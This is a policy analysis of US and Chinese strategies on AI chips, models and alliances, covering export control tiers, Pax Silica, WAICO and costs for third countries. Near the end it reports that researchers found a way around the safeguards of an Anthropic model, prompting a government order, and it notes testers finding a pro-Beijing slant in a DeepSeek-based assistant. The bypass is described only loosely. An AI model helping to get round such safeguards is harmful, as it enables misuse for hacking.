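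The chip trade depends on companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the three main memory makers, and the foreign direct product rule brings the foreign ones within reach of American law. Washington can restrict their sales by requiring licences. BIS now also demands customer records and monthly shipment reports, which give it a limited view of who uses computing power across Southeast Asia. But BIS is much weaker than the companies it regulates. It has a few hundred employees, and it took 17 months longer than Nvidia to blacklist Megaspeed. A foreign government may therefore believe that Washington can cut it off but doubt that Washington will notice what its companies do.

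### Control, diffusion and leverage

The message also depends on Washington's goals, which officials have disagreed about. A Carnegie Endowment guide to the debate, published in late 2024 and based on dozens of interviews in the United States, the Gulf and India, described three strategies.

Control means keeping the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies. Its supporters tend to be security officials and analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in a 2024 memo. If AI is about to become a decisive military asset, a data center in a semi-friendly country is a liability, because the host could steal a model's weights or seize the building. Carnegie cites Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a precedent.

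Diffusion, which Carnegie later called promotion, means selling widely so that other countries come to rely on American technology. American companies favor it, as do analysts who expect slower AI progress. Leverage means trading access for concessions. It appeals to diplomats who want influence over undecided countries and to people who want international standards for AI safety and security. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous or decisive.

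Both of the major rules contain all three:

| Strategy | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Remote Access Rule (2026) | What a partner might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | National quotas and limits on exporting model weights | Licences for five countries and for large rentals to Chinese companies | Washington does not trust us with this much computing power |
| Diffusion | Small orders without a licence, and one authorization for large cloud companies | No licence for American companies in the five countries | We can have American AI, preferably from American companies |
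| Leverage | Larger quotas in return for security assurances | Case-by-case review that considers a government's cooperation | Access depends on what we do |

Combining control and diffusion was a reasonable compromise inside Washington, but it muddles the signal to other countries. Leverage works only if a country believes that Washington will refuse it chips without concessions and approve the sale if it makes them. Officials who want control make approval less believable, and those who want diffusion make refusal less believable. Carnegie also warned that if Washington overestimates how much a country wants its chips, it may alienate the country and lose the sale to China. If it underestimates the chips' value, it may approve sales in return for minor concessions, such as larger purchases of soybeans.

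### How a tier ranks countries

BIS normally grants or refuses a licence to one company, and few outsiders hear about it. The tiers in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule were public and covered whole countries, so every government could see its own place and its neighbors'. The rule put India in the same group as Yemen, and it ranked Poland below Germany, although Poland and Germany are both in NATO and the European Union. The Rhodium Group noted that the rule split the EU's internal market.

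Rhodium inferred that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The tiers had a serious flaw for that purpose, because they signaled to middle-ranked countries that Washington did not fully trust them but gave them no way to earn a higher rank. The Carnegie Endowment wanted officials to offer a way up, and suggested leaving the exact requirements unstated so that they could still bargain. The vaguer the requirements, though, the less a foreign government knows about what alignment would earn it.

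Second-tier partners could also read more into their rank than BIS intended. To qualify for larger quotas, their companies had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Winter-Levy warned that conditions American officials saw as responsible might look to other countries like an attempt to coercively impose American values or entrench the dominance of American companies. Few countries would have reached their caps, so the ranking would have offended them more than it limited their access to chips.

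The November 2026 rule ranks countries differently. It lists five that BIS distrusts, and the stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted. A government on the list at least knows to begin with its own export checks and its data centers' customers. But exposure to China doesn't fully explain the list. Tencent has also agreed to rent a large cluster from a Japanese provider, and Japan is not listed. Japan's own controls on chipmaking equipment may explain the difference, but a Malaysian official could conclude that being a close ally matters more than having no Chinese customers.

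The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country benefiting from alignment with the United States. G42 got its chips, and in 2026 BIS raised the country's status. The example only partly applies elsewhere, because BIS gave the military partnership as its reason for the upgrade, and few other governments could gain such a partnership by changing suppliers.

### Whether other countries get the message

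Researchers long assumed that sanctions against one country also warn others. Venteicher tested this for American sanctions by looking at states in the target's region and states that, like some targets, abused human rights. If these states had heeded the warning, their relations with the United States should have changed after the sanctions. Venteicher found no direct evidence that they did. The study's measures may have been too crude to detect a change, or the states may have understood the warning and ignored it.

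This is a problem for the claim that India or Vietnam will adjust its policy after watching what happens to Malaysia. It is less of a problem for Malaysia, which faces an actual licence requirement as well as a warning. The tiers fell somewhere between these cases, since they covered nearly every country directly but never denied any of them a chip.

### What reversals do to the signal

The US government has often reversed its export control decisions, most visibly on the country tiers, sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, and the short-lived order on Anthropic's models.

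The political scientist Timothy Peterson studied American threats of sanctions from 1971 to 2000. According to a summary in Poliscidata's *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, countries were significantly less likely to give in to a threat when the United States had recently backed down from one against another country. Peterson found weaker evidence that carrying out a threat made the next country more likely to comply. If the same holds for chips, Washington loses more credibility by backing down than it gains by following through.

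Peterson's cases were threats against governments that Washington wanted to change. The chip controls combine a threat with a promise that aligned countries will keep their access. Dropping the tiers weakened the threat, and selling H200s to China weakened both the threat and the promise. The conditions BIS set in January 2026 would have let China buy almost 900,000 H200s that year, about 18 times as many H100-class chips as the abandoned caps would have allowed India over three years. A country that had given up Chinese equipment to get American chips could fairly ask what it had gained. The US government also took a share of the proceeds, which made it look as if it would relax a security limit for money.

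A sudden tightening also damages the promise of access, as in November 2026, when BIS set a 90-day deadline for data-center operators it had reassured in May. Small yearly risks add up. If a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing access to new American chips, the chance of keeping it for five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 59 percent. Chips already installed would usually keep working, but a data center needs new ones to replace them and to meet its customers' growing needs.

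Some parts of the policy have hardly changed. Under both Joe Biden and Trump, BIS has required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world and has restricted the memory and machines that China needs to make its own chips. But its treatment of everyone else has changed repeatedly. Foreign governments therefore have fairly good reason to believe that close ties to China are risky, but much less reason to believe that alignment with the United States brings reliable access.

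Other countries can also learn from a rule that has been dropped. CNAS (2019) observed that the greatest impact of sanctions in general is sometimes what they signal about likely future American steps. The 2025 tiers showed that officials were willing to rank countries, and in November 2026 BIS published another list.

### When a signal pushes countries away

Farrell and Newman warned that governments coerced through a network may leave it, build another or try to turn it against the country that controls it. Their example from the chip industry is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Washington's decision to exclude it from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. But they see a greater danger from allies, who rely more on American networks than China does and are better placed to build alternatives or withhold access to their own hubs. Countries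 stay in a network while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Allies have already used some of this power to limit American policy without leaving the American network. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, restricted exports to China but, as of early 2025, had refused to stop the companies' engineers from servicing machines already there. According to Rhodium, the companies argued that if they stopped, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and foreign suppliers would lose sight of what was happening inside Chinese factories. The Biden administration also left China's main memory maker, CXMT, off the Entity List after partners asked it to, a decision Rhodium called controversial.

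Buyers can leave a supplier most easily when there is no chokepoint. Farrell and Newman note that oil is hard to weaponize in this way because buyers have many sellers. AI models now resemble oil more than chips do, because Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download, and the best of these trails the American frontier by a few months. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, buyers could get strong models elsewhere.

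In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy at the Commerce Department, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, also formerly at Commerce, feared that poorer countries would come to depend on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. They made these predictions in the weeks of the dispute, and a shift on the margin could be small.

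There was some evidence on the other side the same week, when the State Department said that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI as part of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI, chip and mineral supply chains. But a government gives up almost nothing by signing, so the declaration is weak evidence of alignment by the same test that makes the tiers look like cheap talk. A contract to build a national data center on one country's chips would be stronger evidence. The Emirati assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, who was in Washington for the Pax Silica event, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy".

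### When a symbolic rule becomes practical

The expectation of new controls can reduce a country's access to chips before BIS refuses anyone a licence, if companies act on it. After BIS told foreign factories in January 2025 to check whether Chinese designers' chips broke its limits, Rhodium saw the factories immediately become less willing to make any advanced chips for those designers. In 2026, some lenders to Asian data centers tightened their terms for chips meant for Chinese customers months before the Remote Access Rule appeared. Banks have no duty to enforce American policy, but they do not want to finance chips that a borrower may soon be unable to rent out.

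Network effects can amplify these reactions. Developers choose tools partly by guessing what other developers will use, so a public ranking can matter because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. If most companies expect Southeast Asia to keep using Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for those chips, which will help keep the region on them. The reverse could happen if enough companies came to expect a cutoff. Farrell and Newman stress that such a shift is hard to start because many users have to move to a rival network together. The current shortage of Huawei's chips makes it even harder.

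Publicity can also defeat a control's practical purpose. The press reported on possible limits on high-bandwidth memory for China about six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, which gave Chinese companies time to build the stockpile that Huawei was still using in 2026. Washington has to announce its controls, preferably early and clearly, to impress other governments, but it would deny China chips more effectively by acting without warning.

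## What Washington and Beijing offer and ask of other countries

Export controls let Washington withhold technology, but to draw other countries away from Chinese AI, it must also offer them something. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, and in July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Joining either requires little more than a government's signature. Governments get the chips, cloud services, models and loans they want mostly through separate deals.

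### What Pax Silica members sign and get

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica. By late August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. In a January 2026 speech at the Hudson Institute, he said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default".

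A government joins by signing the short *Pax Silica Declaration*, which covers the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to data centers and models. Signatories agree that they should reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. That last phrase lets each government keep its own export rules without committing to American ones. The text never names China. Nearly every sentence states a belief or an intention, and the declaration contains no deadlines, penalties or procedures for expelling a member.

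The benefits are just as loosely worded. Signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which does not oblige Washington to approve any chip licences. Membership gave Singapore little protection in November. On the 15th it signed a follow-up declaration in San Francisco with nine other members, including the United States. On the 16th BIS released the Remote Access Rule, which named Singapore as one of five countries that pose an unacceptable risk of diverting chips. The State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department runs export licensing, and signing a Pax Silica declaration does not exempt a country from export rules. Signing might still help a little, since BIS considers how closely a government cooperates when it reviews licences.

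The San Francisco text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), goes somewhat further than the original. The signatories define what they want to protect, including ports, telecoms networks and any technology whose theft would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They have also proposed five working groups so far, on subjects such as supply-chain security and the adoption of "super intelligence", which a footnote says means artificial intelligence for some participants. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed, and the working groups have yet to turn the definitions into common rules.

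Members can also take part in joint investments and projects. In June 2026 Helberg listed several for the Indian news agency IANS (in IANS's *AI security* (2026)):

- Pax Pass, a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics system in Panama;
- Foundry School, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University;
- an economic security zone in the Philippines.

These are modest sums by the standards of the industry. The Panama package would buy about 2,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

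The Philippine zone is the largest of the projects, a planned 4,000-acre industrial center for electronics and AI-related manufacturing. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April but had not signed the zone's framework agreement by mid-November. Its Board of Investments expected to sign by the end of the year, according to the Philippine Star article *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents say the project will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities.

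In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an analysis for the think tank ORF America, Bean wrote that Pax Silica had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026. Bean supports the initiative and notes its proposed fund, with money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirates' Mubadala. But critics call the initiative unfocused and too centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean wanted investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or construction starts by its first anniversary in December 2026.

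According to the Asia Society, a New York-based institute, many Southeast Asian governments see Pax Silica as an American bid for influence over China, with no enforceable economic terms. Malaysia and Cambodia instead signed binding trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026. BIS put both Malaysia and Indonesia on its November list, so a trade agreement did not guarantee access to chips either.

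### The AI Opportunity statement and the export program

In June 2026, at the second Pax Silica summit, 35 governments, including some that had not joined Pax Silica, signed a broader document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support cross-border investment, light regulation that helps companies test and sell AI, and joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also say they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries.

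That phrase offers partners a role as suppliers as well as customers. A Korean memory maker or a Japanese cloud company could, in principle, sell its products as part of an American-led package. The statement offers less to countries with no such industry. Like the declaration, it contains no commitment that a government could be accused of breaking. It covers both open and closed models and does not exclude Chinese ones by name.

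The American AI Exports Program is meant to turn such language into sales. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set it up in July 2025. Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal names its target countries or regions. The department then chooses priority packages, and the companies behind them can get existing federal support, such as export loans and guarantees, political-risk insurance and feasibility studies. In October 2025 the department was still asking the public basic questions, including how to organise the groups of companies.

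Two features of the program limit its appeal. The packages remain subject to export controls, so a Malaysian buyer may get American financing but still have to wait for a chip licence. They are also less attractive to a government that wants only some of the parts, such as American chips to run its own model. An American company gains from selling every layer together, but the buyer then depends on one country for all of them.

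Access to the best American models has become part of the offer too. At their June 2026 summit, days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The need for such a scheme is a weakness in the offer, because before that month a foreign company could usually buy access to a leading American model without its government being on a trusted list.

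### The warning about Huawei's chips

Washington has also tried to make the main Chinese alternative legally risky. On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. It first said in its press release that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but soon replaced this with a milder statement about alerting companies to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

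Both versions used the same legal reasoning. American export law forbids anyone to buy, use or move an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in connection with it. BIS believes Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made with American software or equipment, which brings them under the foreign direct product rule. Huawei is on the Entity List, so making or supplying the chips would have required a licence. A data-center operator in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi who knowingly installs them could therefore break American law, even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

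The first wording announced a worldwide ban, while the second left each buyer to judge how likely BIS was to act. A company that also wants Nvidia chips, or does business in the United States, has much more to lose than a government agency that buys nothing American. China's Commerce Ministry responded by warning that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational cloud company could face legal threats from Washington for using Ascend chips and from Beijing for refusing them on American orders.

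### The draft letter about choosing sides

At first, Washington did not ask Pax Silica members to avoid Chinese initiatives. Helberg said in January 2026 that there would be no "purity test", because "if you held everyone to that standard, you would quickly run out of friends", according to Fortune (2026).

Seven months later, Reuters described an internal State Department draft of a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Its tone was very different. It told them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that signing Pax Silica was a commitment that ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that its point was "you can't have it both ways". The Reuters report, republished by the South African site TechCentral,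 describes the penalty as exclusion from the American-led coalition and mentions no threat to a country's chip licences.

The threat was therefore weak, because membership still had little value. At least ten of the countries on the address list were not in Pax Silica and would have lost only the chance to join. The draft also asked for more than members had agreed to, since the declaration has no clause about other organisations. Its immediate target was Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, and its larger purpose was probably to discourage others from doing the same.

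The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". As of 21 August it had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The Next Web reported later that month that the letter had not been sent, and on 5 September Fortune still described Washington as preparing it. Kazakhstan was still a member of both groups in October, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

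The San Francisco Declaration in November was an obvious place for Washington to write the demand down, but its text contains no such rule. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories, though. Washington may have decided to build an inner group of closer partners without expelling anyone. It may also have found that members would not accept an explicit ban.

Washington and Beijing have both been urging Southeast Asian governments to join their respective AI groups, according to *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at the university, said such pressure was not new, but that both powers had become much more willing to apply it publicly.

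### Free models and cheap infrastructure

China's most attractive products are its open-weight models, which a ministry or company can download for free, run on its own machines and retrain in a local language. The provider cannot switch the model off, and users' questions can stay on those machines. Using a closed American model means sending each request to a company that the US government can order to stop serving foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June.

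Chinese officials and executives made this case to governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026, Semafor reported. Dozens of them spoke to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia at a side meeting of a Chinese-led group. The heads of the leading American AI laboratories and senior Trump officials were largely absent. Wang Jian, the chief architect of Alibaba's cloud business, compared AI to energy and said it was important for the rest of the world to have a choice.

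Semafor calls the approach "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that AI models process. China spent more than a decade building ports, railways and telecoms networks in developing countries under its Belt and Road Initiative. Supplying models costs much less. The older investments can still help China, because governments already have Chinese suppliers, equipment and loans. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fiber network, for example, with Chinese state loans.

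Emily Weinstein, the former Commerce Department official, said in June 2026 that China can often also supply the associated infrastructure free or far more cheaply, according to Axios. She called the possible result a "Huawei model on steroids", referring to the company's success in selling telecoms equipment to poorer countries. Beijing also promises to teach people to use its technology. The Next Web reports that it has committed 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, but the figure comes from Chinese state media and nobody has independently confirmed it.

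Beijing's message about sovereignty is also easier for many governments to accept. Its position paper, released on 23 July, argued that countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology. Helberg has called digital sovereignty, in the sense of homegrown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive". The two mean partly different things by sovereignty. Beijing mostly means that governments should not interfere with one another, while Helberg was criticizing the cost of each country duplicating what American companies already sell.

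### How widely people use Chinese models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, has the best available adoption figures. They show a large Chinese lead, according to The Next Web:

| Model family | Developer | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | More than 3 billion | Six months |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 418 million | 2026 to about late August |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 227 million | 2026 to about late August |

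Qwen had at least seven times as many downloads as Gemma and 13 times as many as Llama. The monthly difference was probably larger, because the American figures seem to cover nearly eight months. Developers have also made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen, which suggests that many build on it after trying it.

Downloads are a poor count of users, however, because automated systems fetch the same model many times. The totals also do not show which country a download went to or whether anyone used the model. They leave out the most popular American products, the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which people use over the internet rather than download. Chinese developers clearly lead in models that people can run themselves, but the figures cannot show who leads in overall use abroad.

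### What WAICO members agree to

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including ministers from Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to set up WAICO in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries as founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By late August, the agreement had 38 signatories.

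Twenty-five governments had joined Pax Silica and 38 had joined WAICO. One had joined both, so 62 had joined at least one. Roughly two thirds of the world's governments had joined neither.

WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, with a founding agreement that governments ratify. China was the first to ratify the agreement and will run the body's operations for the time being, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November, the Russian business site Klerk reports. China is also the depositary, which means it keeps the official text and records who has joined.

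Its stated functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. None of these functions obliges members to buy Chinese products or leave Pax Silica. The work on standards could matter most in the long run, because if members adopted technical rules that Chinese products already met, those products would be easier to install, and switching to American ones later could cost more. Chinese firms have already helped shape United Nations standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted.

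Beijing also wants political support. At the launch, Xi Jinping asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a clear reference to American export controls. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iranian officials called for fair and affordable access to computing power and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

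Joining WAICO breaks no export control, but Iranian and Russian membership could create a practical conflict with American rules. If members began pooling computing power, a country with American chips could not freely share them, because the Remote Access Rule limits renting to Russian and Iranian companies as well as Chinese ones. The State Department would then have a much stronger argument that the two memberships conflict than it had in August, when it cited only clashing "expectations" in its draft.

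### Where the Chinese offer falls short

China has few AI chips to export because Huawei cannot meet demand even at home, so users of free Chinese models often need American hardware. The largest models, such as Kimi K3, run best on advanced Nvidia chips, and most buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need an American licence for those chips. Smaller, less capable models can run on weaker chips.

The same shortage limits Chinese cloud companies. Their expansion in Southeast Asia relied on Nvidia chips, and BIS has not approved the large shipments that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for. The capacity available to a customer of a Chinese cloud service may therefore depend on a decision in Washington.

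Many officials in Geneva also seemed wary of Chinese models, according to Semafor's reporter there, because developers had not disclosed their training data and studies had found a slant toward Beijing on sensitive subjects. Testers found, for instance, that an assistant based on a DeepSeek model included China's position on Taiwan in its answers about semiconductor policy. The State Department said Chinese partnerships tended to end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard" technical standards.

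These worries depend partly on how a Chinese model is used. Samm Sacks, a China analyst, argues that the models do not censor uniformly and that some answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to reduce its biases, although a small ministry may lack the staff to find and remove them all. American models carry their own assumptions, and outsiders cannot alter the closed ones. Running a model on local machines also keeps users' data in the country, while using a service hosted by a Chinese company does not.

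China may also restrict what other countries can now get for free. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, though Moonshot still released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Under such limits, a country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each new release it could not get. The limits would also weaken Beijing's complaint that Washington hoards technology.

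Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China's AI diplomacy has symbolic importance but not much substance so far. Supporters of Pax Silica have similarly complained that it lacks concrete projects. But Chinese companies' models are already in use, whether or not a government has signed an agreement.

### Which layers a country can mix

A government rarely has to take everything from one side. How far it can combine the two offers depends on the layer:

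| Layer | American offer | Chinese offer | Can a country mix them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The best and most plentiful, but many countries need licences | Huawei's Ascend, with few to spare for export | Hardly. BIS warns that using Ascends may break American law, and Chinese equipment can count against a buyer seeking American chips |
| Cloud | Large American companies, which need no licence to install chips in the five listed countries | Cheaper services from companies such as Alibaba, short of chips abroad | Customers can use both. A data center needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies |
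| Models | The strongest closed models, sold over the internet, and some open ones | Strong open-weight models, free to download | Yes, including Chinese models on American chips. Either government could still restrict new releases |
| Finance | Export loans, guarantees and insurance, plus a few Pax Silica projects | State loans and low-cost infrastructure | Often, but lenders may want their own country's suppliers, and these affect the chip layer |
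| Rules | Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement, both non-binding | WAICO, with a founding agreement and a role in setting standards | Yes so far. The State Department's draft letter would have ended this |

Many governments would like to combine American chips with Chinese models. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that his country wanted America's advanced chips and China's cheaper open models, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Under current American rules, a country could buy Nvidia servers under licence, install them in a state-owned data center, run Qwen for its civil service and belong to WAICO.

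Adding a few racks of Huawei's Ascend chips would put the operator at risk under the 2025 guidance. G42 had to give up Huawei's equipment to get American chips. Renting 1,000 of the operator's H100s to a Chinese developer would require another licence, even if every other customer was local, because the chips total 15.8 million TPP (15,800 each), above the 12 million threshold.

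## What each choice costs a country

Current American rules let a government run Chinese models on American chips, and many governments want to. Whether they should depends on whether combining the two costs more or less than relying on one side alone. Some costs are regular, such as higher prices or extra staff. Others arise only if a supplier's government cuts the country off, as the US government did to foreign users of two American models in June 2026.

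| Cost | American only | Chinese only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | The best chips and models, at the highest prices | Cheap or free models some months behind, and very few chips | Cheap models for routine work, expensive ones for hard tasks |
| Switching | Low for a country that already uses Nvidia chips | High, because developers must adapt software written for CUDA | Staff must test and maintain two sets of systems |
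| Compliance | Licences, customer checks and sometimes security conditions | Possible breach of American law by using Ascend chips | Both sets of rules, and proof that restricted customers stay off American chips |
| Data exposure | American companies must answer American government requests | Chinese companies must answer Chinese ones | Either, unless the country runs the models itself |
| Lost investment | Some Chinese loans and low-cost infrastructure | Most foreign money for AI data centers | Little, unless one side forces a choice |
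| Retaliation | Chinese legal or trade pressure | Loss of American chips | Possible from either side |
| Freedom of action | Washington can restrict chips and closed models | Beijing can restrict new models | Widest, until one side issues an ultimatum |

### Prices, paperwork and retaliation

On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, Anthropic's models process about 12 percent of the text but bring in roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). The same amount of text therefore costs about seven times as much with Anthropic's models as with the others on average. The others include American models, and customers may save Anthropic's for harder work, so this does not directly compare American and Chinese prices. The gap is smaller per completed task, where Anthropic's Opus 4.8 costs about four times as much as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in the Artificial Analysis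 figures.

The cheaper model saves money only if its extra mistakes cost less than the difference in price. GLM-5.2 costs $1.33 less per task than Opus 4.8. If, for illustration, each failed task costs $20 of an official's time, the saving disappears once GLM-5.2 fails about 7 percentage points more often than Opus 4.8. If a specialist has to redo the work for $200, it disappears at about 0.7 points. A government that translates forms and also looks for flaws in power-grid software therefore has a reason to use both kinds of model.

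Changing models is usually easier than changing chips. Developers who use a model over the internet can send their requests to a different one, though they must retest whatever they have built on it. According to Fortune, the typical large company signed one contract with a leading AI lab in 2024 and has sent everything through it since, so many of these companies have never tried an alternative. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's means replacing hardware that the data center has already paid for.

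Using both American and Chinese AI adds paperwork. A data center with American chips may have to show who its customers are. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, AI developers and their customers may now need ways to check users' nationality. China has had its own rules on releasing models since 2023, and Compliance Week, a trade publication, expects that companies will have to satisfy both governments.

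The effects of retaliation are harder to estimate. Washington has threatened import restrictions and Beijing has threatened legal action. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China also dominates the supply of raw materials such as lithium. Choosing a side can also limit a country's other dealings. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

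### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the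 legal duty fell on the models' supplier.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the export control was a last resort against something that could work as a cyber weapon. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve this kind of letter.

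Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. It describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic argues that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

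Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. On this account, foreigners who lost access to Fable could have done the disputed work with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check it. Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the government had still given no official explanation on 18 June, when a bipartisan group of House members demanded one.

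Commerce eased the order on 26 June, letting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. According to Anthropic, these partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still working with the government to give foreign partners access to Mythos. It also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models for testing.

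The direct damage to other countries was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more harm.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department may not have had the power to issue the order. It relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order required a licence for every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown writes that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

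A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access alone to a technology is not a release of it.

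Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The law review essay counters that distributing a compiled program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards to it. Rozenshtein also considers whether some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyber weapons. But the order named the models, not particular kinds of answers.

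Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left no ban for a court to block. The legal question stayed open, so a foreign buyer cannot rely on the lawsuit for protection. Kessler also warned in the July hearing that BIS could restrict other developers' models that skipped the government's voluntary pre-release review, S&P Global reported.

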